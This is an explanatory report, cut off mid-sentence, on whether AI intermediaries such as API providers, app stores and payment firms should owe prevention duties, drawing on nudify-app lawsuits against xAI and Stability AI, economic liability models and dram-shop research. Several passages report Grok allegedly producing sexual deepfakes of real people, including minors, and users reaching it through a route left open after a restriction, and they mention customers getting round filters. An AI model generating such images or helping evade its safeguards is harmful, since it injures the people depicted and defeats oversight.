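# Prevention duties for intermediaries who profit from risky AI use

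## The AI supply chain and who earns from each use

A *prevention duty* is a legal duty to take steps against harm that someone else does, with a penalty or damages for failing to take them. Bars, banks and social media platforms owe such duties in many countries. Courts and legislatures now face the question of whether AI firms should owe them too when a customer uses what they supply to hurt a third person. These firms are *intermediaries*, which supply access, distribution, hosting or payment services to someone who uses AI but do not commit the harm themselves. The user or app operator who commits it is the *primary wrongdoer*. Primary wrongdoers are often anonymous, and many are *judgment-proof*, meaning that they cannot pay damages or that no court can reach them. An intermediary usually has a registered address and funds, and it earns a little from each use, including the harmful ones.

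A single use of an app can involve several of these firms. Suppose a man pays for a week of a face-swap app and uploads a photograph of a colleague. The app is a *nudify app*, one that makes fake nude or sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs. Its operator has no model of its own, so the app sends the photograph to a company that runs one, and that company alters the picture and charges the operator for the request. The company may rent its computers from a cloud provider, which bills by use. The app store keeps part of the man's subscription, and a payment firm takes a fee for processing the payment. The colleague is harmed when the picture is shared in a group chat, but has no contract with any of these firms.

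Three teenagers in Tennessee described a chain of this sort when they sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in March 2026. They allege that a person one of them knew turned real photographs of them, including one from a school yearbook, into sexual images. He used a phone app rather than xAI's chatbot, Grok, or the social media platform X, according to WPLN's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The plaintiffs alleged that the app had bought access to Grok and served as "a cut-out or middleman", as Loller reported in *Three Tennessee teenagers are suing Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Lieff Cabraser, a law firm representing them, alleges that xAI's servers produced the images that such apps' customers requested, and that xAI earned extra profit by licensing Grok to the apps.

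According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the plaintiffs added a second supplier in July, alleging that the app also relied on image tools from Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generator. That supply chain would be different because Stability AI's models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download their numerical parameters and run them without the maker's involvement. The maker generally can't see what users ask for. If the app ran on Grok, xAI's computers handled every photograph, but if it ran on a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI may have had no chance to review or refuse requests.

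Outsiders often cannot tell who supplied the model behind an app. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a survey of the technologies behind fake intimate images, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian found that nudify apps advertise their use of generative AI but do not name the model. A victim may therefore know which app was used and which store listed it long before learning who supplied the model.

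### What each intermediary sells and what it can stop

Ding and colleagues sort these technologies into eleven categories, from training datasets to payment processors. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) divide the whole AI industry into seven stages, from chip makers to users. Five kinds of intermediary are enough to describe the chains above, and each has one way to prevent risky use that best fits its business.

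| Intermediary | What it supplies | How it earns | Main lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| API provider | Access over the internet to a model that it runs on its own or rented computers | Charges by use or by subscription | Refuse a request |
| App store | Listing and delivery of apps | Commission on sales, and advertising | Remove an app |
| Model host | A site from which people download models, such as Hugging Face or Civitai | Paid accounts and paid computing; most downloads are free | Remove a file |
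| Cloud provider | Rented computers and network services | Bills by use | Suspend an account |
| Payment firm | Transfer of money from user to seller | A fee on payments | Delay or block a payment |

Any firm that learns of something worth reporting can also report it. In practice, the API provider is most often the one to learn of it, because the request passes through its computers.

An API provider can also act on a single request without disrupting the rest of the customer's business. When NPR reporters tried the prompt "put her in a bikini" in July 2026, chatbots from Google and OpenAI refused, and a free version of Grok returned an error, Michigan Public reported. But users can sometimes reach the same model through several products. On January 9, 2026, X limited the Grok chatbot on its platform to paying subscribers, after users had made thousands of sexualised images with it. Journalists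 soon found that non-paying users could still reach the model through Grok's website and phone app, as Ding and colleagues recount. Lieff Cabraser alleges that xAI later advertised its "Spicy Mode" as a benefit of the paid service, which would mean the restriction also served to promote subscriptions.

The usefulness of a report depends on what the firm includes in it. A woman who joined the Tennessee teenagers' suit in July alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one childhood photograph of her. By her account, the company sent a single tip about him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the nonprofit that collects such reports in the United States. She alleges that the tip contained none of the images, and that the company did not supply his IP address even after officials asked several times.

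App stores see an app's description and sales, but normally not what users do inside it. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store* reports that Apple and Google take up to 30% of in-app purchases and subscriptions. It puts the revenue of the nudify apps that one watchdog found in the two stores at about $117 million, 30% of which would be about $35 million. The stores also earn from advertising, and Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reports that both companies have run ads for apps of this type. They may also process the payments, which gives one firm two of the levers in the table. Removing an app with many lawful uses blocks those uses too, but threatening to remove it can achieve more than removal itself. Ding and colleagues cite an April 2026 news report that Apple had threatened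 to drop Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes. Apple could not inspect each image, but it could put pressure on the company behind Grok, which was able to.

The model host matters when the supply chain has no API provider. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied fake nude images and videos on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and traced 42.4% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family of open models and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, another open model. A host can take down a model file, but it cannot recall the copies people have already saved or see what they make with them.

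Cloud providers and payment firms are further removed from the images, but they can do more damage to the business behind them. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that cloud providers already measure how much computing each customer uses, because they charge by use, and can cut a customer off at once, much as a bank freezes an account. Those measurements don't show what images the customer is making, however. Ding and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. In May, Mr.Deepfakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with more than 650,000 users, shut down permanently after a service provider, which it did not name, withdrew its service. That year, 47 state attorneys general also asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment firms to refuse sellers of tools for making fake intimate images. A payment firm knows the seller and the amount, but if it withholds the money while it checks what the seller offers,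 it blocks lawful sales as well as unlawful ones.

So the firms that see the least of how AI is used tend to have the broadest power over it. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that, across the industry, rules for firms far from the user are blunt and work best for harms that anyone can recognise without knowing the circumstances, such as sexual images of children. A cloud provider or payment firm will rarely know whether a face-swap is satire or whether the person shown agreed to it.

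### A firm's own product and another person's wrong

This report has so far treated the firms as bystanders who could have intervened, but some of them also made the model that caused the harm. A maker's liability for its own defective product rests on different grounds. In a product claim, the fault is in the design, which should have made the harm impossible or harder to cause, whoever was using the model. If the claim is instead based on someone else's wrong, there must be a primary wrongdoer, and the firm is at fault for serving that person when it could have stopped.

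Two hypothetical cases show how the grounds differ. In the first, a user asks an image tool for an ordinary portrait and it returns a nude. Nobody meant any harm, so there was no wrongdoer for the firm to turn away, but the tool is plainly defective. In the second, the provider of a well-built model with good filters learns that one customer runs a nudify app and has found a way around them. The provider keeps taking the customer's money. Here the complaint is about the continued service, even though the model may be as sound as anyone could make it.

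An API provider that trained its own model can be both maker and intermediary for a single picture, and people who sue tend to plead both. In the class action that the three Tennessee teenagers started, the plaintiffs accuse the AI companies of defective product design and of benefiting from sex trafficking ventures. When Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok on November 23, 2026, Oregon's attorney general said that the company had allowed Grok and X to "create, host, and share" dangerous content and had knowingly designed a product without obvious safeguards (Stanciuc, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, 2026). The defendant, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, houses both the X platform and the former xAI, so it acts as an intermediary when it hosts and shares content and as a maker when it designs the product.

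The same company is contesting a claim in London by Labour MP Jess Asato over sexualised images of her that users made with Grok. One of its defences to the data-protection part of the claim is that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Asato replies that the company built the model, added its own graphic details to users' requests, and published the results from an account it controls.

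The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a user can choose the victim while the company's software supplies much of the picture. The point about prompts is a fair reply to the charge that the company is responsible for what users chose to ask for, but a much weaker reply to a complaint about design, since designers are supposed to consider what people will ask for. If the company did add details to the requests, it begins to look less like an intermediary and more like a participant.

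The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off people who run their own copies, so a claim against it has to be mostly about the model's design. The claim against Stability AI is of this kind. The plaintiffs' lawyer argues that the company filtered sexual material out of the training data for one version of its model, then dropped the safeguard for profit after users rejected that version. Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority for it "categorically wrong".

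Someone other than the original developer may also have modified the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term *downstream developer* for anyone who modifies another developer's model, for instance by training it further on new examples. Downstream developers can remove safety features, deliberately or by accident. The original developer cannot foresee every such change, and the downstream developer may know too little about the model to judge the risk. When an app built on a modified model causes harm, it can be hard to tell whose product was defective.

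### The five parts of a prevention duty

The rules for a prevention duty must specify who owes it, what triggers it, what the firm must do, what defence the firm has and what the consequences are if it fails to comply.

The first part is harder to write than it looks because companies operate at several places in the chain. Google rents out computers, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and runs the Gemini app. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore advise lawmakers to regulate the role a firm plays in bringing about the harm, regardless of what kind of company it is. Google could then owe separate duties as a cloud provider, an API provider and an app store operator.

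The trigger determines how early the firm must act. In the case of the colleague's photograph, a duty could begin when the app operator opens an account with the API provider, when a request looks like abuse, or when the colleague complains. The last would be a *notice-based duty*, which begins only when someone tells the firm about a specific wrong. The firm would not have to search for abuse, but by the time it had to act, the picture would already exist and others may have copied it.

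A firm's duty should match what it can control. Ordering a payment firm to refuse a picture it never sees makes little sense. A duty can demand either effort or a result. Asato is demanding a result, because she wants an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to ensure that Grok cannot make manipulated images of her. A duty to take reasonable steps would allow a filter that sometimes fails.

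The fourth part covers how a firm might escape liability, for example by showing that it acted reasonably or that it could not have known. Some laws offer a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects a firm if it takes certain stated steps. Firms can plan for these steps, but they may also do nothing beyond them.

A firm that fails in its duty can have to pay damages or a fine, or can lose its permission to trade. Only damages go to the person harmed. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the certainty of being caught deters firms more than the size of the penalty. That certainty depends on whether anyone outside the firm can observe what it did. When penalties are heavy and the defence is vague, a cautious firm will turn away lawful customers along with dangerous ones.

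Older law offers three models, and each fills in the five parts differently. Under *dram-shop liability*, a bar that unlawfully serves a customer, usually one who is drunk or under age, can owe damages to people the customer then injures. Licensing with *customer checks*, as in banking, requires a firm to verify who its customers are and what they want the service for, or risk losing its licence. A platform *duty of care* requires a firm to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm across its systems as a whole, so one bad post does not by itself prove a breach.

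## Why the law makes one party answer for another's harm

Courts normally make the person who did a wrong pay for it. Dram-shop liability, bank licensing and platform duties of care depart from that rule because each can penalise a firm for something a customer chose to do. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) is a classic account of when this makes sense. The article introduced the term *gatekeeper liability* for the liability of private parties who could have disrupted a wrong by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Its examples, which predate the commercial internet, are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people with no right to work.

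### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman saw this liability as a supplement to punishing wrongdoers, and thought it likely to succeed only if four conditions hold:

- Serious misconduct continues because no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
- The gatekeeper's own interests give it too little reason to step in.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whoever else might supply the same service.
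- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The face-swapped photograph of a colleague seems to meet the first condition, because the man who ordered it may be untraceable or poor and the app's operator may be abroad.

The API provider behind the app has little commercial reason to step in, because the operator is its customer and the colleague is not. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, call people in her position "involuntary bystanders", since staying off the service would not have protected them. Spier and Van Loo consider the case for liability strongest when the victims are bystanders. A firm may lose nothing when its customers hurt strangers, whereas it stands to lose customers who get hurt themselves.

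It is less clear that the provider can prevent the harm regardless of what the operator wants. If the provider refuses a request, the operator can try another provider or run an open-weight model on rented computers. Huang (2023), in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, describes the same problem in banking, where big banks spend money on checks and turn away suspected money launderers, who then continue laundering through smaller money-service firms. Switching takes some money and skill, so a refusal may still stop the least determined wrongdoers. How many it stops is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a teenager with a phone and a company that runs nudify apps.

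Detection should be cheapest for an API provider because it already handles every request. A cloud provider would have to look inside its customers' systems, which would be expensive and intrude on many people who have done nothing wrong.

### Wrongdoers who cannot pay

Penalties fail partly because some people cannot pay for the harm they cause. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell (1986) analysed it with a formal model of accidents in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a man owns $2,000 and is about to do something that could cause $100,000 of harm. The most he can lose in damages is $2,000, so he has no more reason to be careful than if the harm were $2,000. People in his position take too little care and do dangerous things too often. Someone nobody can identify is in much the same position as someone with no money. The threat of prison can still deter people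 who cannot pay damages, unless they expect to stay anonymous.

A sensible rule, which Spier and Van Loo trace to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is to put the cost of a harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For a sexual deepfake, that is the person who makes it. He can avoid the harm for nothing by leaving the photograph alone, while any firm that tries to stop him has to pay for software and staff. The judgment-proof problem undermines this rule, because making him liable achieves little if he can't pay or nobody can find him. It is then more useful to ask who can avoid the harm most cheaply among the parties a court can reach.

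Another answer is to stop people without money from doing dangerous things. Shavell later studied rules that require people to hold a minimum amount of assets before they take up an activity, and American law has such rules in areas like driving and hazardous waste. These rules would be hard to apply to users of a phone app, because someone would have to check each user's identity and assets. The obvious candidate is the firm that sells access.

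### How much should the intermediary pay?

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that sells its clients access to other people. Each client knows whether it is harmful or safe, but the platform can find out only by screening. Harmful clients gain more from each transaction and cause harm more often than safe ones. In the basic model, the victims have no say in the transaction, as with the colleague in the photograph.

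If each client makes one transaction, the platform's profit per client is

Π(e) = (1−e)λ(p − θb·wp) + (1−λ)(p − θg·wp) − c(e)

The values in this table are invented for illustration. The amounts can be read as dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Π(e) | The platform's profit per client | |
| e | Share of harmful clients that the platform finds and removes | The platform chooses |
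| λ | Share of clients who are harmful | 0.1 |
| p | Fee the client pays the platform | 10 |
| θb | Chance that a harmful client causes harm | 0.2 |
| θg | Chance that a safe client causes harm | 0.01 |
| d | Size of the harm | 100 |
| wp | Damages the platform pays for each harm | 50, 75 or 100 |
| ws | Damages the client pays for each harm | 0 |
| αb | Benefit of the transaction to a harmful client | 15 |
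| αg | Benefit of the transaction to a safe client | 10 |
| c(e) | Cost of screening, per client | e² |

The formula adds the platform's earnings from safe clients and from undetected harmful clients, then subtracts the cost of screening. The platform sets the fee at 10 because that is the most a safe client will pay.

Suppose the platform screens slightly harder. For each additional harmful client it removes, it loses the fee p and saves the expected damages θb·wp. Harmful clients make up a share λ of the total, so a small increase in e brings in λ(θb·wp − p) for each unit of increase. The platform goes on until the cost of a little more screening, written c′(e), equals that gain:

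c′(e) = λ(θb·wp − p)

Safe clients do not appear in this equation because the basic version assumes that screening never removes one by mistake. If a harmful client's expected damages are no higher than its fee, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the platform does not look for harmful clients. The more such a client pays, the greater the liability must be before the platform has a reason to look.

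If screening costs e², then c′(e) = 2e. If the platform owes 50 for each harm, a harmful client costs it 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average. The fee covers exactly that, so the platform does not screen. If it owes 75, it expects to pay 15 in damages and loses 5 on each harmful client. Then 2e = 0.1 × 5, and the platform removes a quarter of them. If it owes the full 100, it loses 10 on each and removes half.

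Hua and Spier find the best level for society by adding up everyone's gains and losses. A harmful client's transaction is worth 15 to the client and costs the victims 20 on average, a net loss of 5. Setting 2e equal to 0.1 × 5 gives e = 0.25, the level the platform chooses when it owes 75. The results for 1,000 clients, 100 of them harmful, are as follows.

| Damages the platform owes per harm | Harmful clients removed | Harm done by the other harmful clients | Cost of screening | Net loss to society |
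|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or less | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 75 | 25 | 1,500 | 62.50 | 437.50 |
| 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 250 | 500 |

The net loss is the harm plus the cost of screening, minus the benefit of 15 that each remaining harmful client gets. Full liability halves the harm, but by this measure it leaves society no better off than no liability, because the screening costs as much as it saves. The platform screens too much because it ignores the 5 that a harmful client keeps after paying a fee of 10 for a benefit of 15. Hua and Spier count that 5 as a gain to society, but the platform never receives it.

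Whether to count that 5 is a moral choice. Hua and Spier weigh everyone's gains equally, which is reasonable for a merchant whose batteries sometimes catch fire but less attractive for the operator of a nudify app. If a legislature ignores the harmful client's 5 but still counts the platform's fee, blocking a harmful client avoids 20 of harm and gives up a fee of 10. The best level of screening is then e = 0.5, which is the level the platform chooses under full liability. So the case for holding an intermediary liable for less than the whole harm is weakest where the primary wrongdoer's gain deserves no weight.

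The platform's calculation also depends on how often victims can trace the harm to it. Ding and colleagues found that nudify apps do not name the model they run on. If only one victim in four can trace the platform that supplied the model, an award of 100 has the same effect on the platform as certain damages of 25, and it won't screen. The award would have to be 300 to have the effect of 75. Spier and Van Loo accept damages above the victim's loss for this reason. Huang points out that if the state catches fewer wrongdoers and punishes them more harshly, firms that served those who go uncaught face less risk of liability and have less reason to turn customers away.

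### When a higher fee drives harmful clients out

Raising the fee costs the platform less than screening, but it helps only if harmful clients will pay less than safe ones. In the example, harmful clients will pay up to 15 and safe ones up to 10, so a fee of 11 would drive away every safe client and keep every harmful one. Spier and Van Loo describe a similar effect in gun sales, drawing on earlier work by Spier and Bruce Hay. If criminals will pay more for a gun than hunters will, a price rise that covers the manufacturer's liability drives hunters out of the market faster than criminals.

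Safe clients become willing to pay a higher fee than harmful ones when clients pay enough of the damages themselves. Hua and Spier put the turning point at ŵ = (αb − αg)/(θb − θg), which here is 5/0.19, or about 26.3. Suppose each client has to pay 30 for any harm it causes. A harmful client then expects to pay 6 in damages, so it will accept a fee of up to 9. A safe client expects to pay 0.30 and will accept up to 9.70. If the platform charges 9.70, the harmful clients leave and the platform doesn't need to screen anyone.

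The platform may still prefer to charge 9 and keep all its clients, because a thousand clients at 9 bring in 9,000, while 900 safe clients at 9.70 bring in only 8,730. If the platform owes at least 13.50 for each harm, it does better with the higher fee. If clients themselves pay more than about 31.4 in damages, the platform will raise the fee without any liability of its own. Fairly modest damages from wrongdoers can therefore do much to make the platform charge a fee that only safe clients will pay. This is a reason to make app operators identify themselves or carry insurance, even if they could never cover the whole harm.

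When clients pay less than ŵ, Hua and Spier's general formula sets the platform's best liability at d − ws − (1 − θg/θb)(ŵ − ws), which has the same turning point. If clients pay nothing, the formula gives 100 − 0.95 × 26.3 = 75, which matches the example.

A non-refundable entry fee can deter harmful clients even if they never pay damages. Suppose the platform charges 10 on application and nothing afterwards, and removes slightly more than a third of harmful clients before they do any business. A harmful applicant who would gain 15 from doing business can then expect to gain a little under 10, which is less than the fee, so it has no reason to apply. Hua and Spier note that this works only if the threat of removal is real. Without liability, the platform would rather take the harmful clients' money.

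Some simplifications in the basic version matter a good deal for AI. It has only one platform, so a client it turns away has nowhere else to go. Hua and Spier extend the model to competing platforms and find that the best level of liability can be lower than for a monopoly. They also consider online shops, whose buyers can decline to buy. If buyers bear all the harm and can see how carefully the platform screens its sellers, they pay less for goods on a careless platform, and liability is unnecessary. That argument doesn't apply to the colleague's case, because the buyer of the face-swap app is the person harming her.

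### Strict liability or negligence

The model uses *strict liability*, which means the platform pays for every harm, however carefully it screened. Under *negligence*, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose a court sets the required level of screening at e = 0.25 and the damages at the full 100. A platform that meets the standard owes nothing and earns about 9.69 per client, while one that falls short earns less than 7.30, so the platform meets the standard and does no more. Negligence avoids the excessive screening that full strict liability produced, as long as the court knows the right standard.

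The victims do worse, however. With 75 harmful clients still in business and 900 safe ones that occasionally cause accidents, the remaining harm comes to 2,400 per 1,000 clients, and the platform compensates none of it. Under strict liability it would compensate everyone who could prove a claim, which would raise its costs and could raise its prices. Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, compare the two rules in a different model and find that both lead to the same precautions but can lead to different levels of use. When the victims are bystanders and consumers pay for the service, negligence leads to more use and therefore more harm. If the service is free, bystander cases have the same level of use under both rules.

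Courts find strict liability easier to apply because they do not have to decide what a reasonable filter would have caught. But more victims would sue, since even a careful firm would owe them money. Spier and Van Loo prefer negligence for most platform harms. They think strict liability could make sense for a firm that is a conduit for material such as child sexual abuse images, if reasonable care would not prevent the harm. They suggest that a notice-based duty may be appropriate where a platform would struggle to detect a wrong on its own.

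A law can also reward a firm for what it does after a wrong. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compared strict liability of companies for their employees' wrongs with rules that reduce a company's liability if it runs a compliance programme or reports wrongdoing to the government. Such a reduction addresses a weakness of strict liability. A firm that must pay for any wrong that comes to light can lose money by looking for wrongs, so an API provider under strict liability might keep fewer records of its customers' requests.

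Rules that reward particular steps also have weaknesses. Tuch (2017) observes in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers, such as the banks, law firms and accountants that serve large companies, may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongs, and that they depend on fees from the clients they are supposed to watch. Several gatekeepers often work on the same transaction, so each may hope that another is checking. The firms behind the face-swap app could do the same. A duty that names one firm and specifies what it must do would make it harder for that firm to rely on the others.

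### The case against immunity

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an internet service as the publisher of what its users post. Spier and Van Loo argue that such broad immunity amounts to setting damages at zero for every harm, even though lawmakers' economic reasons for it rested on little research. Lawmakers expected platforms to police themselves, but platforms earn money from harmful users too, directly through fees or indirectly when provocative content keeps other people watching and attracts advertisers. Screening is also far cheaper than it was in the 1990s, and Facebook disables more than a billion accounts a year, mostly automatically.

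Under this proposal, courts would ask what a firm was capable of preventing, regardless of what it did in the past. If courts treated a record of screening as a reason for liability, firms could avoid liability by never starting to screen.

Spier and Van Loo want a platform's liability to take account of a post's benefits. Suppose a post causes 40 of harm to others, is worth 15 to users and earns the platform 30. The post is worth keeping because its total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm. A platform that owed 40 would take it down, because it earns only 30. If it owed 25, which is the harm minus the benefit to users, it would leave the post up. This calculation suits a heated argument about politics better than a fake nude, because someone has to decide that the viewers' enjoyment counts as a benefit. Deducting that benefit also leaves the victim only partly compensated for her loss.

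A common worry about liability is that it discourages innovation, and the evidence is mixed. Spier and Van Loo cite a 1993 study by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, which found that manufacturers spent more on research as their liability risk rose from low to moderate levels, and less when it was very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found fewer new patents for medical devices in states that capped damages for pain and suffering, which suggests that liability had encouraged invention. Both studies concern companies that can redesign the products they make. A later study by Galasso and Luo is more relevant to intermediaries because it examined lawsuits against both medical implant makers and their wealthy suppliers. Patenting fell among the implant makers and stayed the same among the suppliers. If AI follows that pattern, liability would reduce innovation more among firms that build on other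 companies' models than among the companies that supply them.

A more serious objection is that screening can exclude lawful clients by mistake. Surprisingly, Hua and Spier find that when screening removes some safe clients, the best level of liability stays the same or goes up. The platform loses a fee with each mistake, so it becomes reluctant to screen and needs a stronger incentive. But this argument depends on the fee being as large as the safe client's whole benefit. In the example, a safe client gains 10 and pays 10, so a platform that turns one away bears the full loss.

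Few real services charge anything like that. A model host that gives away most of its downloads loses almost nothing when it removes a lawful file, however useful the file was to other people. In the formula, its p is close to zero, so nearly any liability gives it a reason to remove files. Huang argues that gatekeepers in general refuse too many people when the losses from refusal fall on others. Huang's examples are platforms that comply with takedown requests to avoid liability and banks that reject undocumented customers. Spier and Van Loo suggest a negligence standard, lower damages, or a rule that gives users notice and an appeal before the platform removes them. An appeal seems the most promising of these for free services, because the firm would then lose something when it makes a wrongful removal.

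Another fear is that only large firms could afford to be liable. In response, Spier and Van Loo cite Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who studied hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability law was changing rapidly. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the rise in liability risk increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20%. This suggests that liability leaves room for small firms, but it could also mean that dangerous work moved into companies too small to be worth suing. If so, making API providers liable might encourage small providers that close when the first large claim arrives, and victims would again face a defendant who cannot pay. It would be easier to require minimum assets or insurance from a company that sells access to a model than from its anonymous users, but these requirements would bring back some of the burden on small firms.

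Finally, lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate injured people. Studies that Spier and Van Loo cite estimate that injured people receive between 40 and 57 cents of each dollar that defendants pay, and that most of the rest goes to lawyers and other legal costs. Liability is worth that expense only if it prevents a good deal of harm.

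## Dram-shop liability and what it changed in bars

Dram-shop liability has given American bars a prevention duty for decades, long enough for researchers to measure what it changed. The name comes from the dram, a colonial measure for serving alcohol. *Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability and the Reduction of Alcohol-Related Problems* (Holder, Wagenaar and colleagues, 1990) describes the typical case. A bar serves a customer who is obviously drunk or under age, the customer drives away and crashes into a stranger, and the stranger sues both the driver and the bar.

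Until the 1970s, most state courts let people injured by a drunk driver sue the driver but not the bar that had served him. They treated the drinker's conduct as the sole legal cause of the crash, even if the bar had broken the law by serving him. A few states had older statutes, many from before Prohibition, that made sellers liable. As the campaign against drink-driving grew, more courts abandoned the old rule and accepted that a bar could foresee such a crash and owed care to the people its customer might hit. They continued to hold the drinker liable as well. The company behind Grok is making an argument in London that resembles the old rule, that users determined the content of their own prompts.

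### What the injured person must prove

A stranger who sues a bar over an injury caused by its customer has to show that the sale was unlawful, that the server knew or should have known of the customer's condition, that the sale led to the injury, and how much the injury cost.

Showing that a sale was unlawful is usually the easy part, because nearly every state forbids sales to obviously drunk customers. The exceptions are Florida and Nevada, according to Norton's *Study finds restaurants, bars still serving alcohol to intoxicated patrons* (2024).

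The customer's condition is more contested. Under the "should have known" standard, the stranger does not have to prove what the bartender was thinking. California ABC, the state's alcohol regulator, treats a customer as obviously intoxicated if an average person could plainly see it. The seller must also have seen the signs or had the chance to. A regular who always seems drunk still counts as obviously intoxicated. But the stranger was not in the bar, so they have to rely on witnesses, receipts or the driver's blood test.

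The stranger must then show that the unlawful drink helped cause the crash. If the customer slept in his car and crashed the next afternoon, the claim would probably fail.

Finally, the court calculates the losses and decides who pays. Under *joint and several liability*, the injured person can collect the full amount from any liable defendant. Suppose the losses are $500,000, the court assigns 80% of the blame to the driver and 20% to the bar, and the driver has no money. The bar pays the full $500,000 under joint and several liability but only $100,000 without it, which leaves the injured person to bear the other $400,000.

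### Caps, safe harbours and insurance

State legislatures often responded to the courts by limiting bars' liability. Holder and colleagues concluded that four kinds of limit give bars less reason to take care: caps on damages, higher standards of proof, a requirement to show recklessness instead of ordinary carelessness, and the abolition of joint and several liability. Colorado's cap was $368,260 when ALFA International, a network of law firms, described it. Under a 1988 Indiana statute, servers are liable only if they actually know that the customer is visibly drunk, which favours bartenders who avoid looking.

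Mosher (2011) points out in *Dram Shop Liability and Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives* that some limits on dram-shop liability effectively repealed it. California's supreme court established the liability in the 1970s, and the legislature reversed those decisions in 1979. Carrier Management (2013) reports that the number of states with unrestricted liability for serving drunk adults fell from 25 to 21 between 1989 and 2011. According to ChangeLab Solutions' *2021 PSR Update* (2021), 21 states had liability without major limits at the start of 2021, 23 states and the District of Columbia had it with major limits, and six states had no liability.

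Texas added a safe harbour in 1987 under which a bar can gain immunity by requiring its staff to attend state-approved training. This rule is easy for a bar to plan for and for a court to check, but its value depends on whether the training works. *Environmental Influences on Young Adult Drinking*, a review of research on alcohol policy, found that training can modestly change how servers behave but rarely reduces illegal sales by much, although one study found fewer crashes after a state made training compulsory. Holder and colleagues nevertheless thought that rewards for good practice would do more in the long run than maximum liability, a policy judgement that their data did not test.

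Insurance can also weaken the deterrent effect of liability. If a bar's premium is the same however it serves its customers, it pays no more for the risk of a lawsuit when it is careless. Holder and colleagues found that insurers had little data on claims and set premiums largely by guesswork. In some states, insurance pools for high-risk bars made safer bars subsidise more dangerous ones. A few insurers offered discounts to bars that trained their staff, but they asked only for evidence of the training.

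These discounts were more common by 1996, when Sloan, Liang and colleagues surveyed 778 bar owners and managers for *Liability, Risk Perceptions, and Precautions at Bars* (2000). Of those surveyed, 18% had an insurer that offered one. The bars with such insurers trained their staff more fully and were more likely to give them written instructions on serving. The discount may have encouraged this, but bars that already trained their staff also had more reason to look for an insurer that offered one.

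### The effect on road deaths

The main summary of the evidence is a 2011 review for the Community Guide, a collection of public health recommendations. *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives*, by Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, found eleven studies of dram-shop liability. Six measured deaths in alcohol-related crashes and found a median fall of 6.4%, with a range from 3.7% to 11.3%. Two studies of all road deaths found a median fall of 4.8%.

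The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten of the eleven studies used statistical models to compare American states, and they covered many of the same states and years. If some unmeasured change in the 1980s made the states with liability safer, the same error could affect several of the studies.

North Carolina's courts accepted dram-shop liability at about the time a major drink-driving law took effect, and Holder and colleagues could not separate their effects. The models in the review adjust for other laws, but only those the researchers measured. Two studies also looked at binge drinking and found falls of 1.2% and 2.4%, neither statistically significant.

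Most of the data also predate the limits that many states placed on dram-shop liability in the late 1990s. The Community Preventive Services Task Force still recommends this liability, but its *Alcohol Excessive Consumption* lists the effect of those limits as an open question. The 6.4% estimate therefore applies to an older and often stronger form of the law.

Texas provides a better test because the change there was sudden. Neither the courts nor the legislature there had established dram-shop liability when two families sued bars over fatal crashes, one in January 1983 and the other in November 1984. Newspapers and the trade press covered the suits heavily. Alexander Wagenaar and Harold Holder tracked single-vehicle night-time crashes that caused injuries, a type that often involves alcohol, from 1978 to 1988. They adjusted for national trends and for changes in Texas laws on drink-driving,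 seat belts and the drinking age.

Rammohan and colleagues report that crashes fell by 6.6% after the first suit and by a further 5.3% after the second. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.5% to 11.3% and from 0.4% to 10.1%, so either effect could be very small. Crashes fell when the families filed the suits, several years before the state supreme court ruled in 1987 that bars owed a duty to the public. The declines also lasted, whereas an effect of publicity alone should have faded. A drink-driving law that took effect between the two suits made no significant difference.

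The declines in Texas also came before the 1987 safe harbour, when bars faced a new risk and had no list of steps that would protect them. This is some evidence that uncertainty about liability can make firms careful, though it comes from a single state, and something else that happened there in the same months could account for part of the change.

Police can enforce the ban on serving drunk customers without any lawsuit, but Rammohan and colleagues found only two studies of stepped-up enforcement, and these disagreed:

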